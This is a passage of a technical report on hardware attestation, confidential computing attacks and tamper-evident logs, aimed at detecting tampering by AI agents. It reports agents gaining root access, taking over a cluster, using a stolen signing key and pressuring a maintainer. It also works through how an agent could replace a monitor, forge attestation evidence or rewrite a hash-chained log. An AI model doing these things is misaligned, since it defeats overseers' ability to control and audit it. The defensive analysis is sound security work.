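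The STMicroelectronics chip had passed a security certification that explicitly covered timing attacks. Moghimi and colleagues count this as the second such certification failure, after a flaw in Infineon's TPMs that let an attacker compute some private keys from the public ones. They also found uneven timing in TPMs from Infineon and Nuvoton, but could not use it to recover keys.

Intel learned of the flaw on 1 February 2019 and released new firmware on 12 November. It rated the accompanying advisory, *2019.2 IPU* (2019), which also covers other flaws, as critical. STMicroelectronics supplied a corrected chip, which resisted the attack when the researchers tested it that September. Red Hat's *CVE-2019-11090* explains that the flaw is in the hardware vendors' firmware, so administrators have to install updates from those vendors.

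A quote includes the TPM's firmware version, so a verifier can reject a TPM that still has the old firmware. This does not help if an agent copied the key before the update, because the agent could forge a quote with the new version number. The company would also have to stop accepting the old key.

### Old software that Secure Boot still accepted

BlackLotus is a bootkit, malware that loads early enough to control how the operating system starts. The security company ESET published the first analysis of it in 2023 and described it as the first bootkit found in real use that could bypass Secure Boot on modern firmware. Sellers had offered it on hacking forums for $5,000 since at least October 2022. It worked on fully updated Windows 11 computers with Secure Boot on, even though it exploited a flaw that Microsoft had fixed in January 2022.

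The fix had not solved the problem because older versions of Microsoft's start-up software still had valid signatures and were not on Secure Boot's list of rejected software. Rejecting old software can stop legitimate machines from starting. Microsoft warns that once a computer rejects the certificate Microsoft has used since 2011, it can no longer start from any Windows boot manager signed with that certificate, including those on recovery disks, USB drives and network start-up servers that nobody has updated. Reformatting the disk does not reverse the change, so Microsoft advises administrators to test it thoroughly first.

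Microsoft has therefore moved slowly. It included new protections in its July 2025 updates but left them off by default, according to *CVE-2023-24932 Secure Boot Security Feature Bypass Vulnerability*. In guidance about certificates that were due to start expiring in June 2026, Microsoft said BlackLotus could still use the unsecured start-up path "even today". Computers without the replacement certificates stop receiving fixes for the Windows Boot Manager. But expiry alone doesn't make a computer reject a certificate, so administrators can't rely on it to block old boot managers. In the meantime, a verifier can use measured boot to reject computers that start an old boot manager, as long as the company has removed the old hash from its approved list.

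### Software attacks on confidential computing

Confidential virtual machines have also had flaws that an attacker could exploit without physical access to the server. A timeline on the security blog Unmitigated Risk lists CacheWarp, published in 2023, as the first software attack to defeat the integrity protection in SEV-SNP, AMD's technology for confidential virtual machines. In February 2025, Google reported that AMD processors used an insecure hash function when checking signatures on microcode, the processor's internal instructions. The weakness let an attacker load malicious microcode beneath the confidential virtual machine.

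Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025) note in *Proof of Cloud* that many attacks on confidential computing exploit the hypervisor to observe or infer what the protected machine is doing. An agent with root access on the host therefore has more opportunities to attack than one with root access only inside the virtual machine.

### Genuine evidence from another machine

An attacker may not need to break any hardware on the computer under inspection. *Bootstrapping Trust in a “Trusted” Platform* (Parno, 2008) describes a “cuckoo attack,” in which malware on a user's computer forwards the verifier's request to a TPM in another machine that the attacker owns. That TPM returns a genuine quote showing approved software, so the user concludes that the infected computer is safe.

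The attack works because, as noted earlier, a TPM's certificate may not show which computer the TPM is in. Parno used predicate logic to show where the user's reasoning goes wrong. Let C be the user's computer and T the attacker's TPM. Two of his rules, applied to this case, are:

CompSaysOn(C, T) → On(T, C)

On(T, C) ∧ PhysSecure(C) → TrustedT(T)

Under the first rule, the user accepts that computer C contains the TPM T if C reports that it does. Under the second, a TPM is trustworthy if it is in a physically secure computer. The user knows that nobody has tampered with C's hardware, so she concludes that T, and therefore C, is trustworthy. But T is in the attacker's machine, which is not physically secure, so the rules also imply that T and C are untrustworthy. The first rule is wrong because malware can falsify C's report.

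Disconnecting the computer from the network does not solve the problem, because an attacker who owns the other TPM might physically extract its key and give it to the malware in advance. Requiring a quick reply does not work either. TPMs at the time took at least half a second to identify themselves, and light could circle the Earth about four times while an average TPM produced a signature.

Parno also considered printing a hash of the TPM's key on the computer's case, but manufacturers would have to add the label, and someone could cover or replace it. He found no fully satisfactory solution for a person using an unfamiliar computer. The problem is easier for a company with its own servers, because it can record each TPM's key when it installs the server.

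Engineers still have to guard against valid attestation evidence that comes from the wrong machine. *PRA-TLS* (2026) includes an attack in which a compromised program forwards an attestation request to another machine that is running the approved software. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) deals with a similar gap in network connections, where a customer might receive a valid server certificate from one machine and valid attestation evidence from another. The first machine could read the customer's data, pass it to the genuine service and return the correct answer without the customer noticing.

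An agent can forward an attestation request to another machine using only software, so this attack is more relevant to agents than attacks that require physically modifying hardware. The attack fails if the verifier checks which machine produced the evidence and ties that evidence to the connection the customer is using.

### Devices between the processor and the TPM

On many servers, the TPM is a separate chip, and measurements reach it over a set of wires called a bus. Someone with physical access can fit an interposer, a device that replaces the real measurements with approved ones. The TPM then signs a report containing the false values it received.

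An interposer can also exploit mistakes in the software that communicates with the TPM. NCC Group's *TPM Genie* reports that many TPM drivers were "extremely fragile" and had numerous memory flaws, which could let an attacker compromise the trusted boot process.

The Trusted Computing Group set up a working group on interposers in March 2023. Jeff Andersen of Google, one of its chairs, said that data-centre hardware made it difficult to bond a processor permanently to its TPM (Jacob, 2023, *New TCG Work Group formed to overcome malicious attacks against data centers*). The group proposed a solution in the draft *TPM Active Interposer Mitigation Guidance for Data Centers* (Trusted Computing Group, 2026).

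The draft covers interposers that suppress measurements, send them to a different TPM, or reset the PCRs while the server keeps running. Adding a false measurement without removing the real one is less useful to an attacker, because the server would then fail attestation.

The main defence uses a second root of trust inside the processor's package, where an interposer on the bus cannot reach it:

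1. The processor's root of trust measures the early firmware and derives a key that depends on the result, using the DICE design described earlier.
2. The firmware reads the TPM's public identity key, and the processor's root of trust records a measurement of that key in the processor's certificate.
3. The processor and TPM open an encrypted session. If the firmware detects a missing or altered command, it gives up its own key until the next restart.
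4. The early firmware creates a record in the TPM that disappears if the TPM resets. Later software cannot recreate this record because it does not have the necessary key.
5. A remote verifier checks the evidence from both chips and decides whether this TPM belongs with this processor.

The Trusted Computing Group would prefer to keep all measurements inside the processor's package, so that they never cross the bus. Not every server can do this, so the draft also describes how to protect measurements sent to the TPM, including on servers that lack the newer protocol for encrypted sessions.

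The draft is still open to comment and carries a warning not to design products from it yet. It does not cover newly discovered flaws in approved software, attacks that open a chip's package, or attacks that steal the secrets from which the chips derive their keys. It therefore would not have prevented an attack like BlackLotus if the underlying flaw was new.

Some servers already have programmable chips on the connection between the processor and the TPM. In a warning particularly relevant to agents, the group's draft also notes that an adversary with remote access to one of these chips might be able to carry out an interposer attack without physical access. The group gives no example of this happening, but a company can't assume that every attack on this connection requires a person in the building.

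Building the TPM into the processor or chipset removes the exposed bus but creates other risks. The attacks in *TPM-FAIL* recovered keys fastest from Intel's built-in TPM. *CCxTrust* (Shang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) cites research in which attackers with physical access extracted keys from AMD's built-in TPM by disturbing its voltage.

### The memory attacks of 2025

In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks on the memory encryption that confidential computing relies on, each using a device placed between the processor and a memory module. The attacks affected confidential virtual machines and Intel's SGX, which protects one part of a program, called an enclave.

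| Attack | Cost of device or set-up | Memory type | Technologies defeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Less than €50 | DDR4 | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP |
| WireTap | Less than $1,000 | DDR4 | Intel SGX |
| TEE.fail | Less than $1,000 | DDR5 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP |

Earlier work estimated that observing memory this way would cost about $170,000. Chuang, Seto and colleagues showed in *TEE.fail* that hobbyists could do it with second-hand equipment, tweezers and simple soldering irons.

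TEE.fail had the widest consequences for attestation. Chuang and colleagues extracted an attestation key from a fully updated Intel machine that verifiers regarded as trusted. They could then sign reports falsely stating that software was running with Intel's protection. They also passed attestation for Nvidia's confidential computing, which protects AI workloads on graphics processors, while running those workloads unprotected. They did so by presenting Nvidia evidence from another computer as their own.

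The underlying weakness is that the processors always encrypt a given value at a given memory location in the same way, so an observer can recognise repeated values. Chuang and colleagues explain that Intel adopted this method when it raised SGX's protected memory limit from 512 megabytes to a terabyte. Intel has indicated that a microcode update cannot change the encryption, so existing processors will remain exposed to this kind of attack.

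Intel and AMD regard these attacks as outside the protection they offer. Intel (2025) did not plan to issue a formal vulnerability notice for WireTap or Battering RAM, and it took the same position in *TEE.fail* (2025). It does recommend a memory-integrity setting on some newer processors for additional protection against attacks like Battering RAM. AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigations.

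The vendors' position is reasonable for a locked data centre, but some customers use confidential computing because they don't want to trust the operator. Chuang and colleagues point to blockchain networks that let anyone join with a machine that passes attestation, wherever it is. The operator of such a machine has the physical access and the motive to cheat.

Earlier fixes have not lasted. In 2024, an attack called BadRAM broke AMD's protection with $10 of equipment, according to SecurityWeek. Battering RAM defeated the firmware defences introduced after BadRAM, according to Van Bulck, one of the researchers behind the newer attack. *DisARMed* (Henes, Bowden and colleagues, 2026) extends this type of attack to Arm processors, where the attacker no longer needs kernel access.

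### Proving that a machine is in a known data centre

If vendors will not protect against physical attacks, a customer needs to know who has physical access to the machine. Standard attestation for a confidential virtual machine identifies its software and confirms that the processor is genuine, but does not show where the processor is. Rezabek and colleagues propose adding the location by combining the processor's evidence with a TPM quote that the cloud company vouches for.

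The design covers two arrangements. In the first, the cloud company runs the hypervisor and gives the customer's machine a virtual TPM. The processor's report and the virtual TPM's quote include some of the same start-up measurements, so a mismatch would show that either the report or the quote came from elsewhere. This arrangement relies on the cloud company to operate the virtual TPM honestly.

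In the second arrangement, the customer rents a whole server, and nobody has to trust the software on the host. The server's physical TPM records measurements of the hypervisor and the program that provides the virtual TPM. It releases the virtual TPM's signing key only if those measurements are correct. The confidential virtual machine includes a hash of the matching public key in its processor-signed report, which links the two sets of evidence.

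Rezabek and colleagues proved in a formal model that their design prevents an attacker from combining evidence from different machines. They built a prototype for Intel processors on Google's cloud. AMD's confidential virtual machines lack some of the run-time measurements the design needs, and the researchers knew of no commercial Arm hardware to try it on.

The proof assumes that the cloud company will not attack its own hardware, on the grounds that the damage to its reputation would outweigh any gain. It also assumes that the adversary cannot forge hardware signatures. TEE.fail made such forgeries possible with a key taken from a single processor, so the proof does not directly cover an attacker who already has a stolen key.

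A stricter defence is to accept evidence only from a list of individual processors in known, secure locations. A key stolen from any other processor would then be useless. Chuang and colleagues report that several blockchain projects have been introducing such lists and location checks. Intel also suggests that server owners use platform certificates to show which machines they control.

### What this means for an agent without hands

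An agent cannot install the physical device called an interposer, so it could not carry out the most damaging attacks of 2025 without a person's help. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) notes that TEE.fail requires a compromised kernel as well as the device. An agent with root access might already meet the kernel requirement.

There is little evidence that agents can enlist people for such work. The agent that pressured a software maintainer during AISI's tests tried to manipulate a stranger without being told to, but asking someone to fit a device inside a guarded data centre is a much larger request. Researchers at KU Leuven say that maintenance staff, among others, could carry out Battering RAM and that the attack would leave no trace. Data-centre operators therefore still need to control who opens a server, whether that person acts for an AI agent or for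 anyone else.

Software flaws are the more immediate concern. Models have solved most of the hacking tasks in ExploitGym, and OpenAI's agents obtained root access on shared machines. None of the incidents described earlier involved an attack on a TPM, Secure Boot or a processor's attestation keys, so they are indirect evidence about this hardware. But *TPM-FAIL* showed that certified TPMs can have serious flaws that software alone can exploit, and models, not just specialists, can now search for them.

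A physical attack can also make later software attacks possible. Once someone extracts an attestation key from a processor, a program on any computer can use it to sign false reports. Agents at OpenAI have already used a signing key that other agents had stolen, although that key belonged to a software repository, not a processor.

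## How do these tools apply to the machines that run AI agents?

Existing tools can attest most of the software that an AI agent depends on, because companies choose that software in advance and rarely change it. These tools are much less useful where the agent works, because its job includes installing programs and rewriting files. Several research groups have published designs for attesting agents themselves. Most of these designs protect an agent from the computer's owner, or users from the agent's developer, and only some of that protection also works against the agent itself.

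### What each part of a deployment can prove

| Part | Available evidence | What has no stable reference value |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox image | Hash and signature of the image | Files and packages the agent adds later |
| Harness | Hashes of its program and settings | The conversation and the agent's saved notes |
| Host kernel | TPM quote, IMA list, checks of kernel memory | Kernel data that changes in normal use |
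| Graphics processors | Signed report on firmware and settings | Data in memory during a computation |
| Model weights | Hash, signature or authenticated encryption | Nothing, until the company replaces the model |
| Orchestration service | Measurements of its servers and programs | Its jobs, accounts and permissions |

The sandbox image is easy to check before the agent starts. Spina and colleagues propose comparing each image's hash with an approved list and verifying its signature, as part of a draft framework for MITRE that covers platform, image and runtime evidence. They would also compare the supplier's list of components with the programs the kernel recorded at start-up, to find anything missing or undeclared.

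Suppose an agent starts in an approved container at 9:00, and by 10:00 it has installed 40 packages and written 200 files. The image's hash still matches, but it describes the container as it was at 9:00. A company could approve the packages in advance, but it can't approve the hash of a program the agent hasn't written yet. Spina and colleagues also warn that the kernel's measurements may miss code that a program downloads or generates while running, which is common in AI software written in Python or Node.js.

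The harness changes only when its developer updates it, so IMA can measure it like any other program, provided the harness runs outside the sandbox. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) adds a monitor that checks the agent's configuration by comparing the model, the approved tools and a hash of the system prompt (the agent's standing instructions) with values recorded at setup. Any mismatch stops the run. The check exists only in a simulation, happens once per request and produces no signed report. It also doesn't cover program files, containers or the host, so an agent that altered the monitor could alter the result.

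The tools described earlier suit the host kernel, since the host needs few new programs if the agent works in a sandbox. Confidential virtual machines, which *C8s* (2026) applies to Kubernetes, complicate this. The processor measures the virtual machine's firmware, kernel, initial file system and other software before its operating system starts. These measurements don't cover the host's kernel, so a valid report doesn't show whether an agent has altered the host.

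### Graphics processors

Models usually run on graphics processors, which have their own firmware and memory. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) explains how Nvidia's processors produce attestation evidence. The chip combines a built-in secret with measurements of its firmware to derive a signing key, much as DICE does. It uses this key to sign a report containing 64 records, each with the hash of a component such as firmware or configuration. The report also identifies the firmware and driver versions, which the verifier uses to fetch the right reference values from Nvidia.

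Nvidia's H100 graphics processor can encrypt its traffic with the main processor. According to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), it does not encrypt its own memory or its direct links to other graphics processors, but its successor, the B100, encrypts both. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a system of the B100's generation. A remote party checks an Intel quote for the virtual machine together with Nvidia's report, and the graphics processor releases its encryption keys only if the evidence is valid.

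Spina and colleagues would require a report from every graphics processor, so the whole machine would fail the check if any one of eight did. They would also derive the graphics processor's nonce from the same inputs as the main processor's, which prevents anyone from reusing an old report. A shared nonce can't by itself prove that both chips are in the same computer, because someone could forward the request to another computer, as TEE.fail demonstrated.

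False failures are expensive on these machines. If a company checks 1,000 processors every minute and one check in a million wrongly fails, it will get one or two false failures a day. The Trusted Computing Group notes that AI supercomputers need almost every component working, and that one bad attestation result could lead operators to reject hardware worth millions. It therefore wants nearly all failures to reflect real problems before operators scrap machines over them.

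### Model weights

Nvidia's report covers the processor's own components, so a server could pass while running an altered model. The model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, need a separate check. They stay the same until the company replaces the model, so they have a stable reference value. But Spina and colleagues note that the files can exceed 100 gigabytes. At a gigabyte per second, hashing 100 gigabytes would add 100 seconds to each start.

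Spina and colleagues recommend authenticated encryption instead. The company stores the encrypted weights with a short code, or tag, that depends on the data and a secret key. The server checks the tag when it decrypts the weights, so decryption fails if even one byte has changed. A separate service releases the key only after the server passes attestation. The publisher also signs a list of the weights and related files to show where they came from.

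Anyone with the key could encrypt altered weights and give them a valid tag, so the agent must not have access to the key. Checking the tag also can't detect changes made in memory after the server loads the weights.

Identifying an agent's model is not enough to identify the agent. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) point out in *AI Identity* that an agent's instructions, tools and credentials can all change while the weights stay the same. Even without such changes, the same input can produce different outputs, so knowing which model an agent runs doesn't establish what the agent will do.

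### The orchestration service

A company can attest the servers that run its orchestration service in the usual way, but it cannot attest the service's decisions about which jobs to run and where. When agents at OpenAI became administrators of a cluster in July 2026, they gained the power to change such decisions, possibly without altering any program.

Attestation can limit the harm from an orchestrator's bad decisions. In MITRE's draft, if the orchestrator moves a job to a machine that cannot prove its state, the key service withholds the job's keys. If the orchestrator adds an unapproved container, the container's hash fails the check. An agent that controls the orchestrator could still stop jobs or run approved software for harmful purposes.

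Orchestration systems can also give each running program a short-lived credential. SPIFFE is a standard for these credentials, and SPIRE is software that issues them. Otsuka and colleagues write that this authenticates the container but not its content, and does not guarantee what the program will do next. Spina and colleagues write that SPIRE's checks rely on details such as how the orchestrator scheduled the program, not on continuous hardware evidence. They suggest issuing credentials only to machines that pass attestation.

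This works best if each agent has its own credential. Otsuka and colleagues cite figures showing that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as independent identities, while 45.6% run them on shared keys. Withdrawing a shared key would cut off every agent that uses it, and investigators could not tell from the key alone which agent had taken an action.

### Protecting agents from the cloud operator

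Bodea, Misono and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud*, designed Omega, a system for customers who do not trust their cloud provider. They assume an adversary who controls the hypervisor, the host's operating system, the network and the storage. A customer could give each agent its own confidential virtual machine, but one took about 18 seconds to start in their tests. Omega instead puts many agents in one such machine and separates them with AMD's privilege levels.

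Omega runs a small monitor at the highest privilege level, its platform and orchestrator at the next, and the agents and the model at the lowest. Agents cannot use the network or disk directly, so they have to send requests through the layers above.

Attestation then proceeds as follows:

1. During start-up, Omega records measurements of its software in a virtual TPM and checks the graphics processor's report.
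2. The user sends a nonce. The processor signs a report containing the nonce, a hash of the graphics processor's report and a hash of a new public key.
3. The user checks the evidence and uses the public key to set up an encrypted connection.
4. For each request, Omega hashes the input, the user's rules and the result. It adds these to stored measurements of the agent's code, the model and other data, and returns a report to the user.

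Bodea and colleagues call this differential attestation, because each request requires measuring only what is new. In their tests, attesting the platform took 8.3 seconds, the model 15.6 seconds and the agent 1.6 seconds, but the input and output took about 0.2 seconds. Reusing the earlier measurements could save more than 25 seconds per request.

The researchers also used an automated prover to verify the protocol. Leaving out the timing, the main property is

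AttD(U, r, d, c) ∧ Req(r, a) → Exe(d, r, c, a)

The left side means that user U has verified a report for result d, which came from a platform with configuration c, and that request r requires the application and model configuration a. The right side means that such a platform computed d for r using a. The prover also showed that an attacker learns neither the request nor the result. The proof assumes that the reports from both processors are genuine. Bodea and colleagues exclude physical attacks such as TEE.fail.

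The prototype does not implement the privilege levels, and the evaluation left out trusted boot. The researchers estimate that switching between levels would add at most 0.03% to an agent's running time, but they did not test whether the levels would contain a hostile agent. They also assume that a component behaves as measured once Omega has approved it, and they do not try to defend against its later compromise. The main protection against an approved agent that misbehaves is a set of rules on its actions.

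### Proving that a safety filter ran

The adversary in Proof-of-Guardrail, the system by Jin and colleagues described earlier, is a developer who advertises a safety filter but skips or alters it. The developer's own agent runs beside the filter in the protected environment but is not measured.

The protection is practical for some services. In tests with the open-source agent OpenClaw, it made the filters and the agent's responses take 25% to 38% longer. Signing a statement took about 100 milliseconds, and checking one took 5 milliseconds. The server cost $0.192 an hour, about 18 times as much as a basic server that could run the agent unprotected, mainly because the protected software needs more memory.

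The main weakness for detecting tampering is that the agent itself is not measured. Jin and colleagues warn that if a flaw lets the agent run arbitrary commands in the protected environment, it could bypass the filter. The signed statement would still identify the approved filter. They suggest accepting only text, such as prompts, from the developer, and not programs. This could work for a chatbot, but an agent that administers computers has to run commands somewhere, so a developer would need to keep its tools in a separate environment.

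MITRE's draft includes a simpler check, in which the kernel hashes a filter's configuration files when the filter loads them. Spina and colleagues recommend keeping the rules in their own files, because only the hash of the whole container image covers rules written into the program. If an agent weakened the rules on disk, the check would detect the change the next time the filter loaded them, but it would not detect a change made only in memory.

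### Comparing actions with declared limits

Since an agent's files have no reference values, some designs check its actions instead. In Omega, users and developers write rules for calls to tools and other agents, and the orchestrator blocks any call the rules do not allow. For example, a rule might let a shopping agent use its purchasing tool only once.

Bodea and colleagues tested this with five kinds of attack, each adding malicious instructions to what the agent read. They used 20 user prompts per attack and repeated the tests 10 times. Without rules, the attacks succeeded 90% to 100% of the time. With rules, none succeeded, although stopping one kind of attack, which included changing a payment amount, depended on the user refusing a request for confirmation.

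The researchers wrote both the attacks and the rules, and they used imitation tools. The results therefore show that the rules work when their author has anticipated the attack. The rules didn't fully restore the agent's usefulness. The largest model made the correct tool call for 99% of prompts under normal conditions, 71% when an attacker had added instructions, and 81% when the rules were also active.

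Such rules are easiest to write for tools with one narrow purpose. A tool that runs shell commands can do almost anything, so a rule for it would have to evaluate the text of each command.

*Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) presents AEGIS, a system for supercomputers that many researchers share. AEGIS checks an agent's actions at the kernel level. In the attack it addresses, an adversary hides instructions in files or tools that an agent uses, and the hijacked agent then misuses its owner's legitimate access.

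Each job has a signed profile listing the files, network addresses and tools the agent may use, along with limits on data and running time. A collector on each machine uses eBPF to record six kinds of system call. Once a second, it sends signed evidence to a central verifier, which compares the evidence with the profile. If the agent has broken a limit, the verifier can slow the job, remove its access to files, suspend it or end it. The verifier also raises an alert if one agent writes to a location that another reads soon afterwards, because the two may be cooperating.

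Li and colleagues ran four attacks three times each on a real server, and AEGIS detected all of them. The delay depends on how often the collector reports. Detection typically took half a second when it reported every second, and about five seconds when it reported every ten. With one-second reporting, the attacks typically sent out between 50 and 519 bytes before AEGIS detected them, but an agent with a one-gigabit connection could send about 60 megabytes in half a second.

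In separate simulated tests, AEGIS again detected all four attacks. Network filtering, file auditing and strict sandboxing each detected two, and analysing one agent at a time detected none. Detecting each attack depended on a particular check. Without its optional search for known malicious instructions, for example, AEGIS missed an attack that used a compromised tool. Limits on file paths alone detected none of the attacks.

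AEGIS raised no false alarms in 42 harmless actions. With so few actions, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 7% per action at the 95% confidence level. The verifier used about 0.04% of the processor's time. In stress tests, recording system calls made opening files 24% slower and reading them 28% slower, though the researchers expect ordinary jobs to slow down much less.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that AEGIS permits anything its profiles fail to forbid. They also assume that the kernel, the collector and the scheduler are trustworthy, and that the adversary does not start with root access. They write that AEGIS does not solve the problem of a fully privileged attacker. An agent with root access could alter the kernel or the collector, and the verifier would then receive correctly signed but false evidence.

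For AI systems, MITRE's draft extends its runtime checks with a signed list of the data sources a model may consult and an alert if the software connects to any other source. The draft leaves it to outside tools to detect changes in a model's outputs and does not yet define how those tools should report their findings.

Limits on single actions can also miss harm that develops over many steps. *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) warns that individually authorised steps can together produce an outcome nobody considered when approving them.

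### Connecting a record to the machine that produced it

An agent's transcript can have a valid signature even if someone has modified the machine that produced it. Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, proposes combining a signed record of an agent's actions with a TPM quote. The record states what the agent did, who authorised it and what the outcome was, while the quote provides evidence about the machine.

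A quote can include a small amount of data chosen by the software that requests it. Sokolov uses this space for a combination of the outcome's hash and the verifier's nonce:

quote = Sign(AK; PCR values, q), where q combines H(outcome) and the nonce

The TPM signs the quote with its attestation key (AK). If someone later changes the outcome, its hash will no longer match the one in the quote. One platform configuration register (PCR) also contains a measurement of the model, so the verifier can tell whether the machine loaded the expected version.

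Sokolov tried four cases:

| Case | Result |
|---|---|
| Approved state and a new nonce | Accepted |
| Different model measurement | Mismatch detected |
| Old quote sent in reply to a new nonce | Rejected as out of date |
| False outcome presented with a genuine quote | Rejected |

Sokolov's demonstration shows that the protocol can work, but it provides no evidence about real machines because it used a software imitation of a TPM, an invented action record and a made-up value in place of a real model's hash. Sokolov also notes that models often generate text partly at random, so an investigator can't always confirm an output by repeating the computation.

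The quote protects the outcome from later changes but doesn't show that it was true. If the agent on the test server alters the harness after a normal start and records that it changed no files, the start-up measurements still match, and the TPM signs whatever hash the altered software supplies. IMA might reveal a modified harness program when it next runs, but it would not detect a change made only in memory. Sokolov mentions IMA as a way to measure the model but did not include it in the experiment.

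### How the designs fare against three degrees of access

The next table compares the designs for an agent confined to a sandbox without root access, an agent with root access on the host, and an agent that can influence which software the company approves.

| Design | Confined to a sandbox | Root access on the host | Influence over approved software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omega | Rules limit its calls; inner separation untested | Cannot read or alter the protected machine, but can stop it | Harmful approved software passes |
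| Proof-of-Guardrail | Works if the agent cannot run commands beside the filter | Altering the filter changes its measurement | A harmful filter passes, though outsiders can inspect its code |
| AEGIS | Detected all four test attacks | Its assumptions fail | A lax profile permits harmful actions |
| Sokolov's proposal | Works if the harness and TPM are out of reach | Can attach a genuine quote to a false record | Harmful approved software passes |
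| MITRE's draft | Can detect unexpected programs and connections | Cannot read or alter the protected machine, but can stop it | Customers cannot override the supplier's values, but a harmful release from the supplier passes |

An agent that escapes onto the host has much the same powers as a dishonest cloud operator, so protection against such an operator is also useful against the agent. If the processor's protection holds, the agent can't read or alter other agents' work inside a confidential virtual machine. The company would still need measured boot, IMA and kernel checks on the host to find out what the agent changed there.

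Confidential computing can also hinder the company, which needs a monitor like those in 00SEVen or RealmEye to inspect a suspected agent inside the protected machine. Omega's inner privilege levels could help by keeping the orchestrator out of the agent's reach, but the prototype lacks this protection.

None of the five designs provides a reference value for a working sandbox. AEGIS comes closest to removing the need for one, because it checks whether the agent stayed within its limits, whatever the files now contain. It also depends most directly on an uncompromised kernel. A company could run the agent in a virtual machine without access to the host, and use a TPM and IMA to check the host's kernel and its monitoring software. Li and colleagues did not test this combination.

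### What companies have deployed

Some of the necessary hardware is commercially available. In September 2025, *Confidential LLM Inference* reported that only Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud offered H100 processors in confidential mode for production use. No provider yet offered the newer B100 in that mode. Proof-of-Guardrail ran on an ordinary Amazon cloud service.

Companies also sell services that run agents. Bodea and colleagues list Google, Cloudflare, Microsoft, Databricks and Amazon. The list shows that hosted agents are common, but it doesn't show whether these companies attest the machines that run them.

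The clearest public example of attestation for AI is Apple's Private Cloud Compute, described earlier. Jin and colleagues cite a June 2025 Anthropic report on running models confidentially in trusted virtual machines, among other work on keeping data and model weights secret. Both are designed to protect data from other people, not to detect tampering by an agent.

Less public evidence exists about the machines laboratories use to run their own agents. The plan OpenAI published after the July incident did not mention attestation. The Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* describes how a cloud company can check that a machine has approved hardware and the intended software, but names no company that does this for agents. Companies may have such protections without announcing them, since publishing the details could help an attacker.

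## Can a record of an agent's actions be protected from the agent?

Engineers can build a log that an agent cannot rewrite unnoticed, even if the agent later takes control of the computer that holds it. This works only for entries written before the agent took control, and only if a key or a summary of the log is stored somewhere the agent can't reach. No log design can guarantee that the log includes every action or that its entries were true when written.

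### Linking entries in a chain

Most tamper-evident logs use a hash chain. The logging software stores a value beside each entry, which it computes from that entry and the previous value:

Y(j) = H(Y(j−1) || entry j)

A TPM extends a PCR by the same rule, but a log keeps every intermediate value.

The next table shows a log of four entries from the test server. It uses the toy rule from the PCR example, which multiplies the previous value by 3, adds the new entry's number and keeps the last two digits. The four entries have the numbers 12, 45, 31 and 20. The agent then rewrites entry 2 so that it shows the agent only reading the monitor's settings, which changes the entry's number from 45 to 18.

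| Entry | Value stored in the log | Value recomputed after the change |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Agent logs in | 12 | 12 |
| 2. Agent replaces the monitor | 3 × 12 + 45 = 81 | 3 × 12 + 18 = 54 |
| 3. Agent alters the kernel | 3 × 81 + 31 = 274, so 74 | 3 × 54 + 31 = 193, so 93 |
| 4. Agent runs the tests | 3 × 74 + 20 = 242, so 42 | 3 × 93 + 20 = 299, so 99 |

An auditor who recomputes the chain finds the first mismatch at entry 2, where the log holds 81 but the altered text gives 54. If the agent replaces the 81 with 54, the check on entry 2 passes but the check on entry 3 fails, because the log still holds 74 there instead of 93. The agent can correct that value and then the last one, after which the log ends in 99 and passes every check.

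The agent can rebuild the chain because computing a hash requires no secret. A copy of the original final value, 42, kept on another machine would expose the change. That single value protects all four entries, since the agent would need a false history that also ends in 42 to escape detection. Finding one is easy with the toy rule but infeasible with SHA-256.

### Keys that change after every entry

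A secret key can protect entries that nobody has copied yet. In 1997, the cryptographers Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee defined a goal called forward integrity: an intruder who takes over a machine cannot forge the entries it wrote earlier. A fixed key does not achieve this, because the machine needs the key to write its next entry and the intruder would find it there.

Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, described a scheme that replaces the key after every entry. They published a journal version, *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*, in 1999. The logging machine first shares a starting key, A(0), with a trusted machine elsewhere. For each entry it then takes three steps:

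1. It computes the chain value Y(j) from the encrypted entry and the previous value.
2. It computes a tag, Z(j) = MAC(A(j), Y(j)), which nobody can forge without the key A(j).
3. It computes the next key, A(j+1) = H(A(j)), and permanently overwrites A(j).

A hash cannot be run backwards, so someone who has A(4) can compute A(5) but not A(3). The trusted machine kept A(0), so it can derive every key and check every tag.

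Suppose the agent obtains root access on the test server just after the server finishes entry 3. It finds A(4), so it can write any entry 4 it likes. If it changes entry 2, the chain values for entries 2 and 3 also change, and the agent has no keys to make new tags for them. It can delete earlier entries but cannot replace them, and it cannot cut the log short and make it look as if logging ended normally, because a finished log needs a closing entry with a valid tag. However, if the agent takes over before the server has overwritten the current key, it can forge the newest entry.

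Forward integrity works better against human intruders than against AI agents. An intruder has to break in first, so the logging software can record the break-in and delete the keys it used before the intruder gains control. A company may, however, give an agent root access at the start of its task. If the logging software runs on the same machine, the agent could copy the first key and derive all the later ones. It could then write a complete false history with valid tags, which the trusted machine would accept unless it had already received some of the real entries.

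Schneier and Kelsey also proposed that machines exchange their latest chain values and log the ones they receive. An agent rewriting one machine's history would then have to alter logs on other machines too.

If a logging scheme uses the same keys to create and check the tags on log entries, anyone who can check the tags can also forge them. *Logcrypt* (Holt and Seamons, 2005) separates writing a log from verifying it, so members of the public can check a log without being able to forge entries.

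### Logs that outsiders can check

Checking a hash chain is slow because the auditor has to go through every entry. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, arranged the hashes in a tree instead. If h1 to h4 are the hashes of four entries, the tree is

h12 = H(h1 || h2)

h34 = H(h3 || h4)

root = H(h12 || h34)

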